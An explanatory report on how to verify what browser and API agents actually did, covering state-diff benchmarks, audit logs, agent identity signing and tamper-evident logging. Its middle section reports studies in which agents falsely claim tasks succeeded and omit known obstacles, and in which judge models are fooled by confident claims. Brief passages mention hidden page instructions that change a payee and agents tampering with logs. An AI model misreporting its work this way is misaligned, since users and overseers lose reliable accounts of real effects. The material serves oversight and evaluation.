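Benchmark designers control the websites in their tests, so they can compare the complete stored data from before and after a run. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, provides copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb, with 112 tasks for browser agents. The copies start with fixed data and keep every change in `localStorage`, a storage area inside the browser. When the agent finishes, the evaluator checks the differences between the first and last states against a list of expected values. For tasks that require an action, the agent passes only if every value matches exactly.

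Checking what the server stored catches an agent that misjudged its own work. In one case, an agent had to put two items in a cart on the copy of Amazon. It clicked the wrong button for the second item, bought only the first and concluded that it had finished. The stored order would contain only one item, whatever the agent reported.

REAL's sites have no separate server that holds the data, so the comparison shows what the page's code stored in the browser. It cannot test cases where the browser and the server disagree. The fixed lists may also be imperfect. *WAREX* reports using REAL's language-model evaluator for all 112 tasks because it was more accurate than the `localStorage` check.

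A list of expected changes does not by itself detect unexpected ones. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software through APIs, addresses this by treating any unlisted change as a failure. It records every row that the agent added, deleted or updated, and then compares them with assertions. For the payment, an assertion might look like this:

```json
{
  "diff_type": "added",
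  "entity": "payments",
  "where": {"payee": "supplier", "amount": 480},
  "expected_count": 1
}
```

If the agent clicked twice, the assertion would fail because there would be two matching rows. WebArena-Verified's network rule would accept the same run because it requires only one matching request. If the agent also deleted a customer record, the task would score zero because no assertion covers the deletion. The designer can exempt fields that change automatically, such as the time of the last update.

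Other benchmarks apply the same idea to different settings. *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests web agents in several languages, checks database records and the final page. When a task implies that nothing else should change, it also checks for other changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final data of 507 business tasks with a reference and detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. It adds checks for requirements that cannot be confirmed from the database alone. *ClawsBench* (2026), which is distinct from ClawBench, includes simulated email, so its comparison also covers who received a message.

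Even a complete comparison measures only the net change, so it could miss that an agent deleted a record and then restored it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks whether the user had authorized each step that changed data, as well as whether the final data are right.

The database comparison itself can give the wrong result. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, runs the reference solution to get the right answer, and never restores the agent's version. This did not affect the benchmark's own software, but the researchers' software read the database again after scoring and found the reference solution's data there. As a result, an agent that wrote nothing to the database and only said goodbye passed the check.

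A team can test its checker with a run that does nothing, which should fail. It can also make a known change and confirm that the checker detects it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) did this before its experiments by deliberately damaging each database and confirming that its comparison detected the damage. The paper never accepted the agent's account as evidence.

### How often do agents report success when nothing changed?

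*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark, tau2-bench, compared the final data with what each task required. The data were wrong in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (about 36% of the failures, or 6% of all runs) the agent told the customer that the work was done.

Agents falsely reported success in just under half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Independent checking may have reduced the false reports, but Advani had only one such setting and does not treat the result as proof. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often explained in its reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking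 whether it had.

Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Agents recorded success or failure in a database when they finished. In the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analysed, 75.8% of the entries were "success". The analysis excluded agents that always recorded success. The runs used much older models, such as GPT-4o, so the figure does not describe current systems.

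Having another language model review the run was a poor substitute for checking the data. When 10% of the tau2-bench runs could be reviewed, the best judge model found 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word patterns found 72%, though half of its warnings were false alarms. The judge models tended to accept confident closing messages as proof of success, and giving them the full task specification did not solve the problem.

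None of these agents operated a browser, and Advani leaves open whether the results apply to web navigation. The closest evidence comes from *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which reviewed runs of web agents and found the same kind of failure. Agents filled in forms or clicked preliminary buttons and then declared success, although the database contained an empty cart or no booking. The usual judge had looked only at the last screenshot and had been told to believe claims in the agent's text that the screenshot did not support.

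Other measurements show that an agent's report and the result can differ in either direction. On WebPageBench's public leaderboard, completion rates differed from the rates confirmed by the sites' event logs by as much as 41 percentage points, and which rate was higher depended on the software that ran the agent. In Li's study of repeated actions, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. For the €480 payment, such a report would be correct that the supplier had been paid but would omit the second €480 payment.

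Developers now measure this behaviour in their own models. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success as a problem it found. The problem persists in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both November 2026 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. An agent that leaves a declined transfer out of its report has not invented a payment, but the reader could still wrongly conclude that the money was sent.

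## What do account activity records show, and whom do they name?

A read-back can confirm that the payment site created pay_731, but it may not show who requested the payment. An investigator can check the account activity record for that. This record is the service's log of actions in an account, with the time and identity for each. The service keeps the log on its own servers, so it may be available even if nobody recorded the agent's browser. It can also include actions from other devices, such as a payment that a colleague made on a phone.

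### Logs at five services

The table compares the logs that five services offer to business customers. It draws mainly on Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Microsoft's *Search the audit log*, GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* and Stripe's *Activity logs*.

| Service | Events | Identity fields | Delay | Retention | Access and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
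| Google Workspace | Activity in Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other apps, sign-ins, and administrators' changes | Account and, for many events, IP address | Usually a couple of minutes, but up to a couple of hours for Calendar | 6 months for most logs | Administrators; available to all Workspace customers, though some logs depend on the plan |
| Microsoft 365 | Activity in email, files, Teams and administration | User, type of user and IP address, sometimes with the app and session | Typically 60 to 90 minutes for the main services, with no guarantee | 180 days, or longer with certain licences | People with an audit role; on by default for enterprise customers |
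| GitHub (enterprise) | Changes to code repositories, members and settings | User who acted, user affected, country and optionally IP address | None given | 180 days, or 7 days for Git events | Enterprise owners |
| Salesforce | Logins, page views, report exports and requests from other software | User, IP address and a key for the login session | 3 to 6 hours for hourly files, at least a day for daily ones | 1 year with a paid add-on | Users with the right permissions; most event types cost extra |
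| Stripe (security log) | Changes to keys, roles, passwords and security settings | Person or program that acted, and the item affected | At least 10 minutes | 6 months | Software with a key that can read the log |

Stripe's security log includes some movements of money, such as transfers between balances in its card-issuing service, but not ordinary payments or refunds. If an agent clicked "Refund" in the Dashboard, Stripe's website for account holders, an investigator would need other records, including the request log. That log contains the request and Stripe's response, and users can filter it by whether a request came from the Dashboard or directly from software.

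The other record is a list of events, each describing a change to a payment, refund or other object. According to Stripe's *The Event object*, an event includes the object and can include the identifier and idempotency key of the request that caused the change. The event has no field for the person who clicked. If the request identifier is empty, the change was automatic, such as a subscription renewal.

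Checkout.com, another payment company, does name the user for each action in its Dashboard. Its *User activity* log lists the user's role and email address, the browser, the operating system and the IP address. But the log leaves out failed actions, so if an agent tried ten times to change a security setting and the site refused each time, the log would not include any of those attempts.

On some sign-in entries, a status of "Succeeded" means only that the HTTP exchange worked, according to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema*. The sign-in itself may have failed, in which case a separate field gives the reason.

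Consumer accounts usually offer much less. A personal GitHub account has a security log that goes back 90 days, according to GitHub's *Reviewing your security log*. An online bank typically shows customers the payee, amount and date of a payment, but not the session or browser that submitted it. The bank may hold those details. In the EU, a customer can ask for a copy of their personal data, which may include some of those details, but the bank normally has a month to reply.

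### When do entries appear, and how long do they last?

An investigator who checks a log too early may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. pay_731 appears in the payment site's log six minutes after the click, so a search at 10:18 would find no payment. With Microsoft's typical delay, an action at 10:15 would appear between 11:15 and 11:45. In Salesforce's hourly files, it would appear between about 13:15 and 16:15, or later.

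Google warns that, in rare cases, some entries never appear. Salesforce says that its log files "aren't a system of record", because an outage or a move between servers can leave gaps. Its hourly files may also lack events that the daily files contain. A missing entry is therefore only weak evidence that an action did not happen, even after the usual delay.

Logs can also contain the same event twice. Salesforce sometimes resends data after a transmission failure, and GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* warns that the log entries GitHub sends to a customer's own storage may include duplicates. An investigator could therefore mistake one deletion for two. The `_document_id` field in GitHub's entries, listed in *Security log events*, should help to identify duplicates.

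Retention periods vary by record. For an action on December 1, 2026, a log with 180-day retention would keep the entry until about May 30, 2027. GitHub would delete an entry for a Git event, such as a code upload, after about December 8. Stripe shows GET requests for 31 days, so a status check sent by GET would disappear in early January 2027. It shows other requests for 15 months, so a refund request would remain visible until about March 2028. Stripe's *List all events* goes back only 30 days.

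How long Microsoft keeps an activity record depends on the licence of the user who performed the action. According to its *Audit log retention policies*, Microsoft keeps email, file and account records for one year if that user has a licence for E5, one of its higher-priced business plans, or certain add-ons, and for 180 days otherwise. Keeping records for ten years requires a further licence. A company that gives its agent a separate account on a cheaper plan could therefore lose the agent's records six months before those of its employees. Buying a better licence later does not extend how long Microsoft keeps records already stored.

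The safest approach is to copy the logs regularly. GitHub can stream them to storage the customer controls, but this covers only activity after someone turns streaming on.

### Matching the log entry to the request

A correlation identifier is a value present in two or more logs that lets an investigator match their entries. Suppose the payment site's activity log contains this:

```json
{
  "event": "payment.created",
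  "object_id": "pay_731",
  "amount": 480,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "user": "j.martin",
  "session_id": "s_58c1",
  "ip": "203.0.113.24",
  "occurred_at": "2026-12-01T10:15:02Z",
  "available_at": "2026-12-01T10:21:02Z"
}
```

The best value to match is the object identifier, pay_731, because it also appears in the browser log's response to POST /api/payments. The event type matters too, because only `payment.created` corresponds to the POST. If somebody later viewed or cancelled the payment, those entries would also contain pay_731.

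Microsoft's keyword search may not find the identifier if it appears only in the details specific to one service, because the search covers only the fields that all Microsoft's services share. If a search finds nothing, the investigator should export the entries for the period and search their full text. Checkout.com's request logs are easier to use because, according to Checkout.com's *API logs*, an investigator can search the past 30 days by payment identifier.

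**Request and session identifiers.** If there is no object identifier, a request identifier is the next best. Stripe's *Request IDs* explains that each API response has a `Request-Id` header, and the same value identifies the entry in the request log. A HAR file would contain this header if the browser contacted Stripe directly. On most shopping sites, the shop's server makes some of the requests to Stripe, so their identifiers would be in the shop's logs.

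A session identifier is less precise because one session can contain hundreds of actions. Salesforce's `LOGIN_KEY` links all the events in one login session, and Microsoft's records can include identifiers for the session and the access token. These values usually differ from the session cookie in the browser log, since anyone who could read a working cookie in a log could take over the session. The investigator can instead match one entry by its object identifier, then use the session identifier in that entry, here `s_58c1`, to find the other actions from the same session.

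A match on account, IP address and time is the weakest kind. Everyone in an office may share one public IP address, and an agent in a hosted browser has the browser provider's address. In records from some Microsoft services, the address can belong to an application acting for the user, such as the web version of Office.

The time needs care because a log may show when an action happened, when the service wrote the entry or when the entry became available. The example has separate fields for the first and last of these. If it showed only 10:21:02, the investigator would have to subtract the delay. An entry that appears at time *t*, in a log whose delay is between *d*<sub>min</sub> and *d*<sub>max</sub>, belongs to an action in this range:

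> *t* − *d*<sub>max</sub> ≤ time of the action ≤ *t* − *d*<sub>min</sub>

Suppose test payments on this site took between five and eight minutes to appear. The action would then have happened between 10:13:02 and 10:16:02, and the browser's payment request at 10:15:02.040 is within that range. A busy account could have many other requests in the same three minutes.

### A second payment of €480

Now suppose somebody else pays the same supplier another €480 at 10:15:40, and that the site's log shows times only to the minute. An investigator would find two entries:

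| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | pay_731 | pay_732 |
| Amount and payee | €480 to the supplier | €480 to the supplier |
| Time | 10:15 | 10:15 |
| User | j.martin | j.martin |
| IP address | 203.0.113.24 | 203.0.113.24 |
| Session | s_58c1 | s_9d20 |

The browser log contains one payment request and a response with pay_731, so the first entry matches. The second entry has a different session identifier, so that payment probably came from another login, perhaps on another computer in the same office. If both entries had the session `s_58c1`, the agent might have clicked twice while the recorder missed a request, or the user might have paid from another tab.

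If the connection had failed before the response arrived, the browser log would not contain pay_731. The amount, payee, user, address and time would fit both entries equally well. The investigator could establish that the site had created two payments worth €960, but not which one came from the agent's recorded request. Times to the second would help only if the site's and browser's clocks agreed closely enough.

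An idempotency key would resolve the ambiguity if the site's log included it. The browser creates or receives the key before it sends the payment, so the key would be in the recorded request even if no response arrived.

### Why the log names the user

The entry for pay_731 lists j.martin as the user because the agent's request carried j.martin's session cookie. The log's user field therefore shows whose login the server accepted but not whether a person or an agent clicked "Confirm".

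A company could blame an employee for a payment that an agent made without permission. An employee could also make a payment by hand and blame the agent. The activity log would look the same in both cases.

Other fields may help distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A hosted browser's IP address would stand out if j.martin normally works from the office. The browser name is less useful because it is the same for the user and an agent working in the user's copy of Chrome. GitHub records the authentication method only for actions taken outside its web interface, so this field would not be available for a browser agent's clicks.

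GitHub has a field called `actor_is_agent`, and GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains how to find the activity of Copilot, GitHub's own AI agent. Google logs the activity of agents built in Workspace Studio, according to its *Run a search in the audit and investigation tool*. These services can label the agents they run themselves. If another company's agent clicks buttons in a person's browser, GitHub has no obvious way to tell that an agent is acting, so an action without an agent label was not necessarily taken by a person.

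Three methods can record the agent's identity in the log: a separate account for the agent, a token that names both the user and the agent, and a signature on each request. In late 2026, these methods were at very different stages of adoption.

### Separate accounts for agents

The simplest method is to give the agent its own login. The company could create a user called `payments-agent` on the payment site, with permission to pay existing suppliers up to €500. The log would then name `payments-agent` instead of j.martin, and the company could close the account without affecting anyone else. This works on any site that allows several users, even if it has no support for agents.

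Microsoft has built agent accounts into Entra, its system for managing accounts and sign-ins. Each identity in the Entra audit log has an `agentType` property. The value `notAgentic` means an ordinary user or app, `agenticAppInstance` means an individual agent, and `agentIDuser` means a user account that belongs to an agent. Administrators can also filter the sign-in log to show only agents.

Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that older alerts and reports do not recognise these new labels. Software that reads the audit log through Microsoft's programming interface must send a particular header to receive `agentIDuser`. The separate Microsoft 365 schema has user types for administrators, applications and guests but none for AI agents, so an investigator may have to look up the account in Entra to find out what it is.

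When the agent has a separate account, the activity record proves only that somebody or something used that account's login. An employee who knows the password could still have made the payment. The account name also doesn't show who gave the agent the task, unless the company separately records which user started each run.

Many consumer services allow only one login per customer, so their users cannot give an agent its own. A business may have to pay for another user licence to do so. If several agents use the same account at once, the log cannot distinguish them.

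### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

A delegated token is a piece of signed data that lets one party act for another within set limits. It solves a problem that separate accounts leave open, because the log can show both who acted and on whose behalf. With OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account, the process could work like this:

1. j.martin logs in and allows the agent to make payments.
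2. The agent identifies itself to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the payment site.
3. The server creates a token that names j.martin and the agent, and signs it.
4. The agent sends the token with the payment request.
5. The payment site checks the signature, the limits and the expiry time, then writes both names in its log.

The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens has a field called `act` for the party that is acting. The contents of the token might be:

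```json
{
  "sub": "j.martin",
  "act": {"sub": "payments-agent"},
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796120400
}
```

Here `sub` is the user, `scope` is what the agent may do, and `exp` is the expiry time (10:20:00 on December 1), written as seconds since the start of 1970.

Some services already record both the person and the agent. In GitHub's entries for Copilot, `user` is the person who started the activity, and `agent_session_id` links the entry to an agent session. Microsoft 365 records can name both a user and an app that acted for them. The security company Red Canary describes three ways an agent can operate in Entra: independently, through its own user account, or on behalf of a person. When an agent acts on behalf of a person, Microsoft's access rules apply to the person who signed in. A rule that selects only the agent's identity does not cover these requests, and Microsoft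 has added a separate template for them.

The main obstacle for browser agents is that websites identify users by cookies. When an agent clicks "Confirm" on an ordinary page, it sends j.martin's cookie, and the page has no way to accept a token. The payment site would have to accept the token at login, start a session marked as delegated, and copy the user's and agent's names into every entry from that session. Most existing systems are designed for agents that call a service's programming interface directly.

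A valid token proves that the authorization server allowed the agent to act for j.martin, but not that j.martin wanted this particular payment, because `payments:create` would also cover €840 to someone else. A narrower token could specify the payee and the amount. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a thief who copied one before 10:20 could make a payment that would be logged as the agent's. Tying the token to a private key held by the agent prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

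### Signed requests

HTTP Message Signatures is an internet standard, published in 2024, for signing chosen parts of a request. Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and AI agents. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The browser, or a proxy behind it, adds a signature to each request, and the website uses the public key to check it. In simplified form, the headers on the payment request might be:

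```http
POST /api/payments
Signature-Agent: "(address of the operator's public keys)"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796120102;expires=1796120162;
    keyid="k7Qd";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(signature):
```

`Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, which here is the website's name (`@authority`), the `Signature-Agent` header, the creation time, the expiry time and the key. The website rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks it against the signature. If somebody changed the website's name or the expiry time, the check would fail.

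The signature above does not cover the payment. Somebody who intercepted the request could change €480 to €840 in the body, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the agent's software would also have to sign the method, the path and a digest (a short value calculated from the body). It could add a number that the website accepts only once, so that nobody could reuse the signature in the minute before it expires.

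A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's key signed those parts of the request. The operator may have millions of users, so the signature does not identify the user or the task. The session cookie still identifies the user. If the payment site stored the result of the signature check next to the account name, its log would show that a request from that operator's agent had arrived in j.martin's session.

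The result of the signature check may never reach that log. Many websites use a company such as Cloudflare to filter their traffic, and that company can check the signature before the request reaches the website's own server. To record the result, the website's developers would have to pass it on and add a field for it.

OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and Cloudflare and AWS added signing to their hosted browsers the same year. The main purpose was to help websites tell known agents from other bots, so that they block fewer known agents by mistake. Signing is harder for agents that run as extensions in a user's own browser, because if every copy contained the operator's key, any user could extract it and sign requests as the operator.

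### Should an agent have to identify itself?

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its Comet shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a site's decision whether to admit them. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising business.

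Amazon has a good reason to want to know when software places orders, particularly if it has to deal with mistaken purchases. But labeling agents' requests would let a shop block agents that compare prices, or charge higher prices to people who use them. People who rely on an agent because a disability makes a website hard to use could also lose access. These risks give developers a reason to leave their agents' requests unsigned, and a log that labels only signed requests would be least informative about the agents that don't identify themselves.

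Another concern is who decides which agents are trustworthy. Anyone can create a key, but websites are more likely to accept keys on a list kept by a large traffic-filtering company. A small developer or a person who runs their own agent may find it hard to get on that list.

If all of an operator's users share a key, a website learns little about any of them from a signature beyond which agent they use. If each user had a separate key, websites could compare keys and track a user from one site to another, even without cookies. Using a different key for each website would prevent this.

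Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials as another solution. An agent could prove that a trusted issuer had approved it, or that it had stayed within a request limit, without revealing which agent it was. This may be enough for a news site that wants to limit automated traffic. It would be of little use for the €480 payment, because the company needs the log to identify the agent. The payment site already has j.martin's identity, so naming the agent there reveals much less than it would on a site that j.martin visits anonymously.

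## What should the combined log entry contain, and how is it protected?

No single log covers the whole €480 payment. A listener in the page records the click, the browser log has the request and response, and the payment site's activity record has the user's name. A combined entry brings these facts together and states how each one was matched to the next. One minute after the click, it might look like this, with the addresses shortened:

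```json
{
  "entry": "act-17",
  "version": 1,
  "recorded_at": "2026-12-01T10:16:00Z",
  "action": {
    "type": "click",
    "target": "button 'Confirm'",
    "at": "2026-12-01T10:15:02.000Z"
  },
  "request": {
    "at": "2026-12-01T10:15:02.040Z",
    "method": "POST",
    "url": ".../api/payments",
    "body": {"amount": 480, "currency": "EUR", "payee": "supplier"},
    "raw": "browser.har, entry 2"
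  },
  "response": {
    "at": "2026-12-01T10:15:02.310Z",
    "status": 202,
    "body": {"id": "pay_731"}
  },
  "confirmation": {
    "state": "observed",
    "source": "status check sent at 10:15:04.300",
    "payment_status": "processing"
  },
  "account_record": {
    "state": "not_observed",
    "reason": "log entries take 5 to 8 minutes to appear"
  },
  "other_effects": {
    "supplier_email": {
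      "state": "not_observed",
      "reason": "no recorder covers the site's outgoing email"
    },
    "second_payment": {
      "state": "not_observed",
      "reason": "payment list not yet read again"
    }
  },
  "correlation_ids": {"payment": "pay_731"},
  "links": [
    {"from": "action", "to": "request",
     "method": "call stack leads to the handler for 'Confirm'",
     "confidence": "medium"},
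    {"from": "request", "to": "response",
     "method": "same DevTools request identifier",
     "confidence": "high"},
    {"from": "response", "to": "confirmation",
     "method": "both contain pay_731",
     "confidence": "high"}
  ]
}
```

The entry is a summary, so `raw` points to the original request. The original log also keeps the analytics message and the timed poll, in case someone later disagrees with leaving them out of the entry.

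Each link has its own confidence label. The label for the link between the click and the request follows the ranking of linking methods, where a call stack gets "medium". A link between records can be labeled "high" if they match exactly on an identifier that belongs to one request or one payment, and "low" if they match only on amount and time. A conclusion that depends on several links should get the lowest of their labels. The claim that this click created pay_731 is therefore "medium", even though two of the three links are "high".

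Storing the method beside the label lets the team correct labels later. If a test shows that call stacks on this site often lead to the wrong handler, the team can find every link that relied on them and lower its label. If the log stored only the label, the team would have to examine every entry again.

### "Not observed" and "did not happen"

An empty field could mean that nobody looked, that the recorder could not have captured the event, or that the event did not occur. The entry avoids this ambiguity with three states:

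| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `observed` | A record contains the event | The response contains pay_731 |
| `not_observed` | No record contains it, but it may have happened | The email to the supplier |
| `checked_absent` | A check that should have found it did not | No second payment in a later payment list |

A `checked_absent` value needs the time of the check, its method and the period it covered. The log also has to show that the recorder was working, which the recorder can do by writing a short entry every ten seconds, even when the browser sends nothing. If those entries stop at 10:14:50 and resume at 10:15:30, a request missing from that interval can be marked only as `not_observed`, not `checked_absent`.

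By 10:30 the activity record is available, and somebody has read the payment list again through a separate session. The recorder adds a second version and leaves the first unchanged:

```json
{
  "entry": "act-17",
  "version": 2,
  "amends": 1,
  "recorded_at": "2026-12-01T10:30:00Z",
  "changes": {
    "account_record": {
      "state": "observed",
      "event": "payment.created",
      "object_id": "pay_731",
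      "user": "j.martin",
      "session_id": "s_58c1",
      "occurred_at": "2026-12-01T10:15:02Z",
      "available_at": "2026-12-01T10:21:02Z"
    },
    "other_effects.second_payment": {
      "state": "checked_absent",
      "method": "compared payment lists from 10:14 and 10:30"
    }
  },
  "add_links": [
    {"from": "response", "to": "account_record",
     "method": "same payment identifier",
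     "confidence": "high"}
  ]
}
```

Software can display the latest state by applying the changes in order. The first version still shows what the company knew at 10:16, which matters if somebody asks why an employee tried the payment again at 10:18. The company can also use it to reverse a mistaken amendment. The supplier's email remains `not_observed` until, for example, the supplier forwards a copy. When the bank statement arrives, a third version can record that the money left the account.

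### Why a network log is dangerous to keep

The browser log behind this entry contains j.martin's session cookie. Anyone who gets the file can copy the cookie into another browser and use the payment site as j.martin, usually without entering a password or phone code. This works until the session expires or the site revokes it.

A company that records all its agents' sessions may collect such cookies for many employees and websites in one place, which would make the evidence store itself a target for attackers.

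#### The Okta breach

Okta provides login services to other companies. Its support staff routinely ask customers for HAR files to reproduce browser problems, according to its first advisory on the breach of its support system (Okta, 2023). *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) gives the company's fuller account.

From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to support files associated with 134 Okta customers. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers. The intruder got in through a service account, a login meant for software. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's password was saved in that profile. Okta thinks the password most likely leaked through a compromise of the employee's Google account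 or personal device.

The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29. Okta searched its logs for access to support cases, but the intruder had opened the files through the "Files" tab, which produced a different type of log event. Okta's investigators did not identify the downloads for 14 days. On October 13 another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an IP address that the intruder had used, and they searched for it and found the service account.

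Okta disabled the account on October 17 and revoked the tokens in the files it knew about. The next day it found that its logs lacked the intruder's final hours of access. It ran the query again to fill the gap and found more downloaded files, whose tokens it revoked on October 19. The early searches would have supported only `not_observed` in the combined entry, because they did not cover every way of opening a file.

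The figure of 134 covers only access to files. According to BTW Media, Okta disclosed a second exposure on November 29, after recreating reports the intruder had run.

#### What changed afterwards

Cloudflare was one of the five customers. It says the attack affected no customer information or systems, and it responded by releasing a free tool that removes session cookies and login tokens from HAR files. Johnson writes in *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* that the tool runs in the user's browser, so Cloudflare does not receive the secrets.

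Google also changed Chrome's export, which now leaves out the `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `Authorization` headers by default, according to Chromium's *Export sanitized HARs by default*. To include them, users have to turn on a setting and choose an export "with sensitive data". Adobe's *How to generate a HAR file* dates the new default to Chrome 130.

This protects people who export a file from the Network panel, but a recorder that builds its own log from DevTools events still receives the cookies and has to remove them itself. Chrome's export also keeps request bodies and addresses, which can contain secrets. According to the Authelia login software project, HAR files from its users may include a username and password in one request and a token in the address of another. A "sanitized" file could therefore still contain the password an agent typed.

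Support staff also have reasons to ask for the full file. *What is a HAR file?*, from the data-science software company Posit, tells customers how to turn the sensitive export back on, because Posit's engineers need the missing headers in most cases. Companies that want central control can use a network rule from Cloudflare (2026) that detects HAR files that have not been through its sanitiser. The rule can block the upload or send the user to the sanitiser first.

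### What to remove, and what it costs

Removing every secret would also remove evidence. For example, without any trace of the cookie, an investigator could not tell whether two payment requests came from the same login. Replacing the cookie with a hash, a short value calculated from the data, preserves that information because the same data always produce the same hash.

An ordinary hash does not hide data that somebody can guess. Amounts up to €10,000 have only a million possible values in cents, and a computer can hash them all in about a second to find the match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so nobody without the key can run this test. The company should store the key separately from the log.

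| Data | Treatment | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookies and `Authorization` values | Replace with a keyed hash | The value itself, though equal hashes still show a shared login |
| Signed login tokens | Remove the signature | Proof that the token was genuine, though the user and expiry time remain |
| Passwords and one-time codes | Drop | Whether the agent entered the right one |
| Secret tokens in addresses | Replace with a keyed hash | The exact link the agent opened |
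| Amount, payee and bank details | Encrypt | None for people with the key, but others cannot search for them |
| pay_731, request identifiers and idempotency keys | Keep | None |
| Bodies of unrelated responses | Encrypt, then delete after a set time | Text that may have misled the agent before the click |

Cloudflare's tool already sanitises the tokens of one of its own products so that support staff can still read them but a thief cannot use them. Johnson calls this "just enough" sanitisation.

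Deleting unrelated responses can destroy evidence. If an earlier page contained a hidden instruction for the agent to change the payee, that page's body may be the only record of it. A company could keep these bodies for 90 days, for example, and longer if somebody disputes a payment.

Ending the agent's session after each task reduces the danger without removing any evidence, provided the site cancels the session on its server and doesn't just delete the cookie from the browser. After the breach, Okta began to offer a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. This prevents a thief on another network from using a copied token, but it might also interrupt an agent in a hosted browser whose address changes.

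### Detecting changes to the log

An agent, intruder or employee with write access to the log could delete the record of a payment. The first protection is a separate recorder that sends each entry to storage the agent cannot write to. The recorder's login should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the storage should block deletions until a set date. If the recorder also signs its entries with a key that the agent cannot read, the agent cannot add convincing false ones.

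An administrator of the storage may still be able to alter entries. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The recorder calculates a hash for each entry from its contents and the hash before it:

> *h*<sub>17</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>16</sub> ‖ entry 17)

*H* is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. If somebody changes €480 to €840 in entry 17, its hash no longer matches. Recomputing that hash makes entry 18 fail, and so on to the end of the chain. Removing an entry from the middle has the same effect. Amendments are added at the end as new entries, so the earlier hashes stay intact.

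Somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change. To make this detectable, the recorder regularly sends the latest hash, without the payment details, to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. If it does this at 11:00, anyone who later changes the payment entry will produce a chain that does not match the signed hash.

The timestamp proves that the entry existed by 11:00, but somebody could have altered it between 10:16 and 11:00. For payments, a timestamp every minute would be safer. Entries added after the last timestamp can also disappear from the end of the chain unnoticed. The chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, even if it is false.

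Deleting personal data from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. To avoid this, the recorder can encrypt the sensitive fields before it calculates the hash. When the company destroys the encryption key, the fields become unreadable but the hashes still match.

### Can the company prove the response to an outsider?

If the payment site later denies accepting the payment, the company's HAR file would not settle the dispute, even with an intact hash chain, because the company could have invented the response before recording it. In a TLS connection, the browser and the server share the keys that authenticate the data. The server does not sign its response separately, so whoever controls the browser can produce a false transcript that passes the same checks. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot. An intercepting proxy would not help, because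 the company controls the proxy too.

TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that adds a witness to the connection. A research lab of the Ethereum Foundation develops it. The company could use it to prove the payment's status:

1. Its software asks the payment site for the record of pay_731. During the connection, the software and a witness, called a notary, each hold part of the keys, so the software cannot forge a response alone.
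2. The software reads the response. The notary sees only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a statement that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them.
4. Later, the company shows an outsider the amount, the payee and the status. A mathematical proof confirms that these match the signed exchange, while the cookie and the rest of the response stay hidden.

Requesting the record after the payment is more practical than notarising the original payment request. TLSNotary uses its own TLS software, so the browser's ordinary payment request would not pass through it. A notary cannot be added once the connection has ended, and sending the POST again to obtain a proof could pay the supplier twice.

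The proof shows only that the site reported a payment of €480 in that session, not that the report was correct, that the supplier received the money or that the agent's click caused the payment. The outsider also has to trust that the notary did not help the company fabricate the session. Using several independent notaries would make such collusion less likely, but the proof will not persuade the payment site's lawyers if they distrust all of them.

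Speed is another limit. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a small request and response took between 3.6 and 15.5 seconds on average, depending on the network and software. The software also has to upload about 30 MB before the connection begins, which takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second. These delays would be acceptable for one disputed payment, but recording every click this way would be slow.

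Proxy mode is faster, taking one to two seconds in the same tests. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic itself, and the company's software then proves that the traffic came from a real TLS session. This requires the additional assumption that nobody can redirect the notary's connection to a false server. The payment site may also mistake the notary for a bot and block its address, according to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026).

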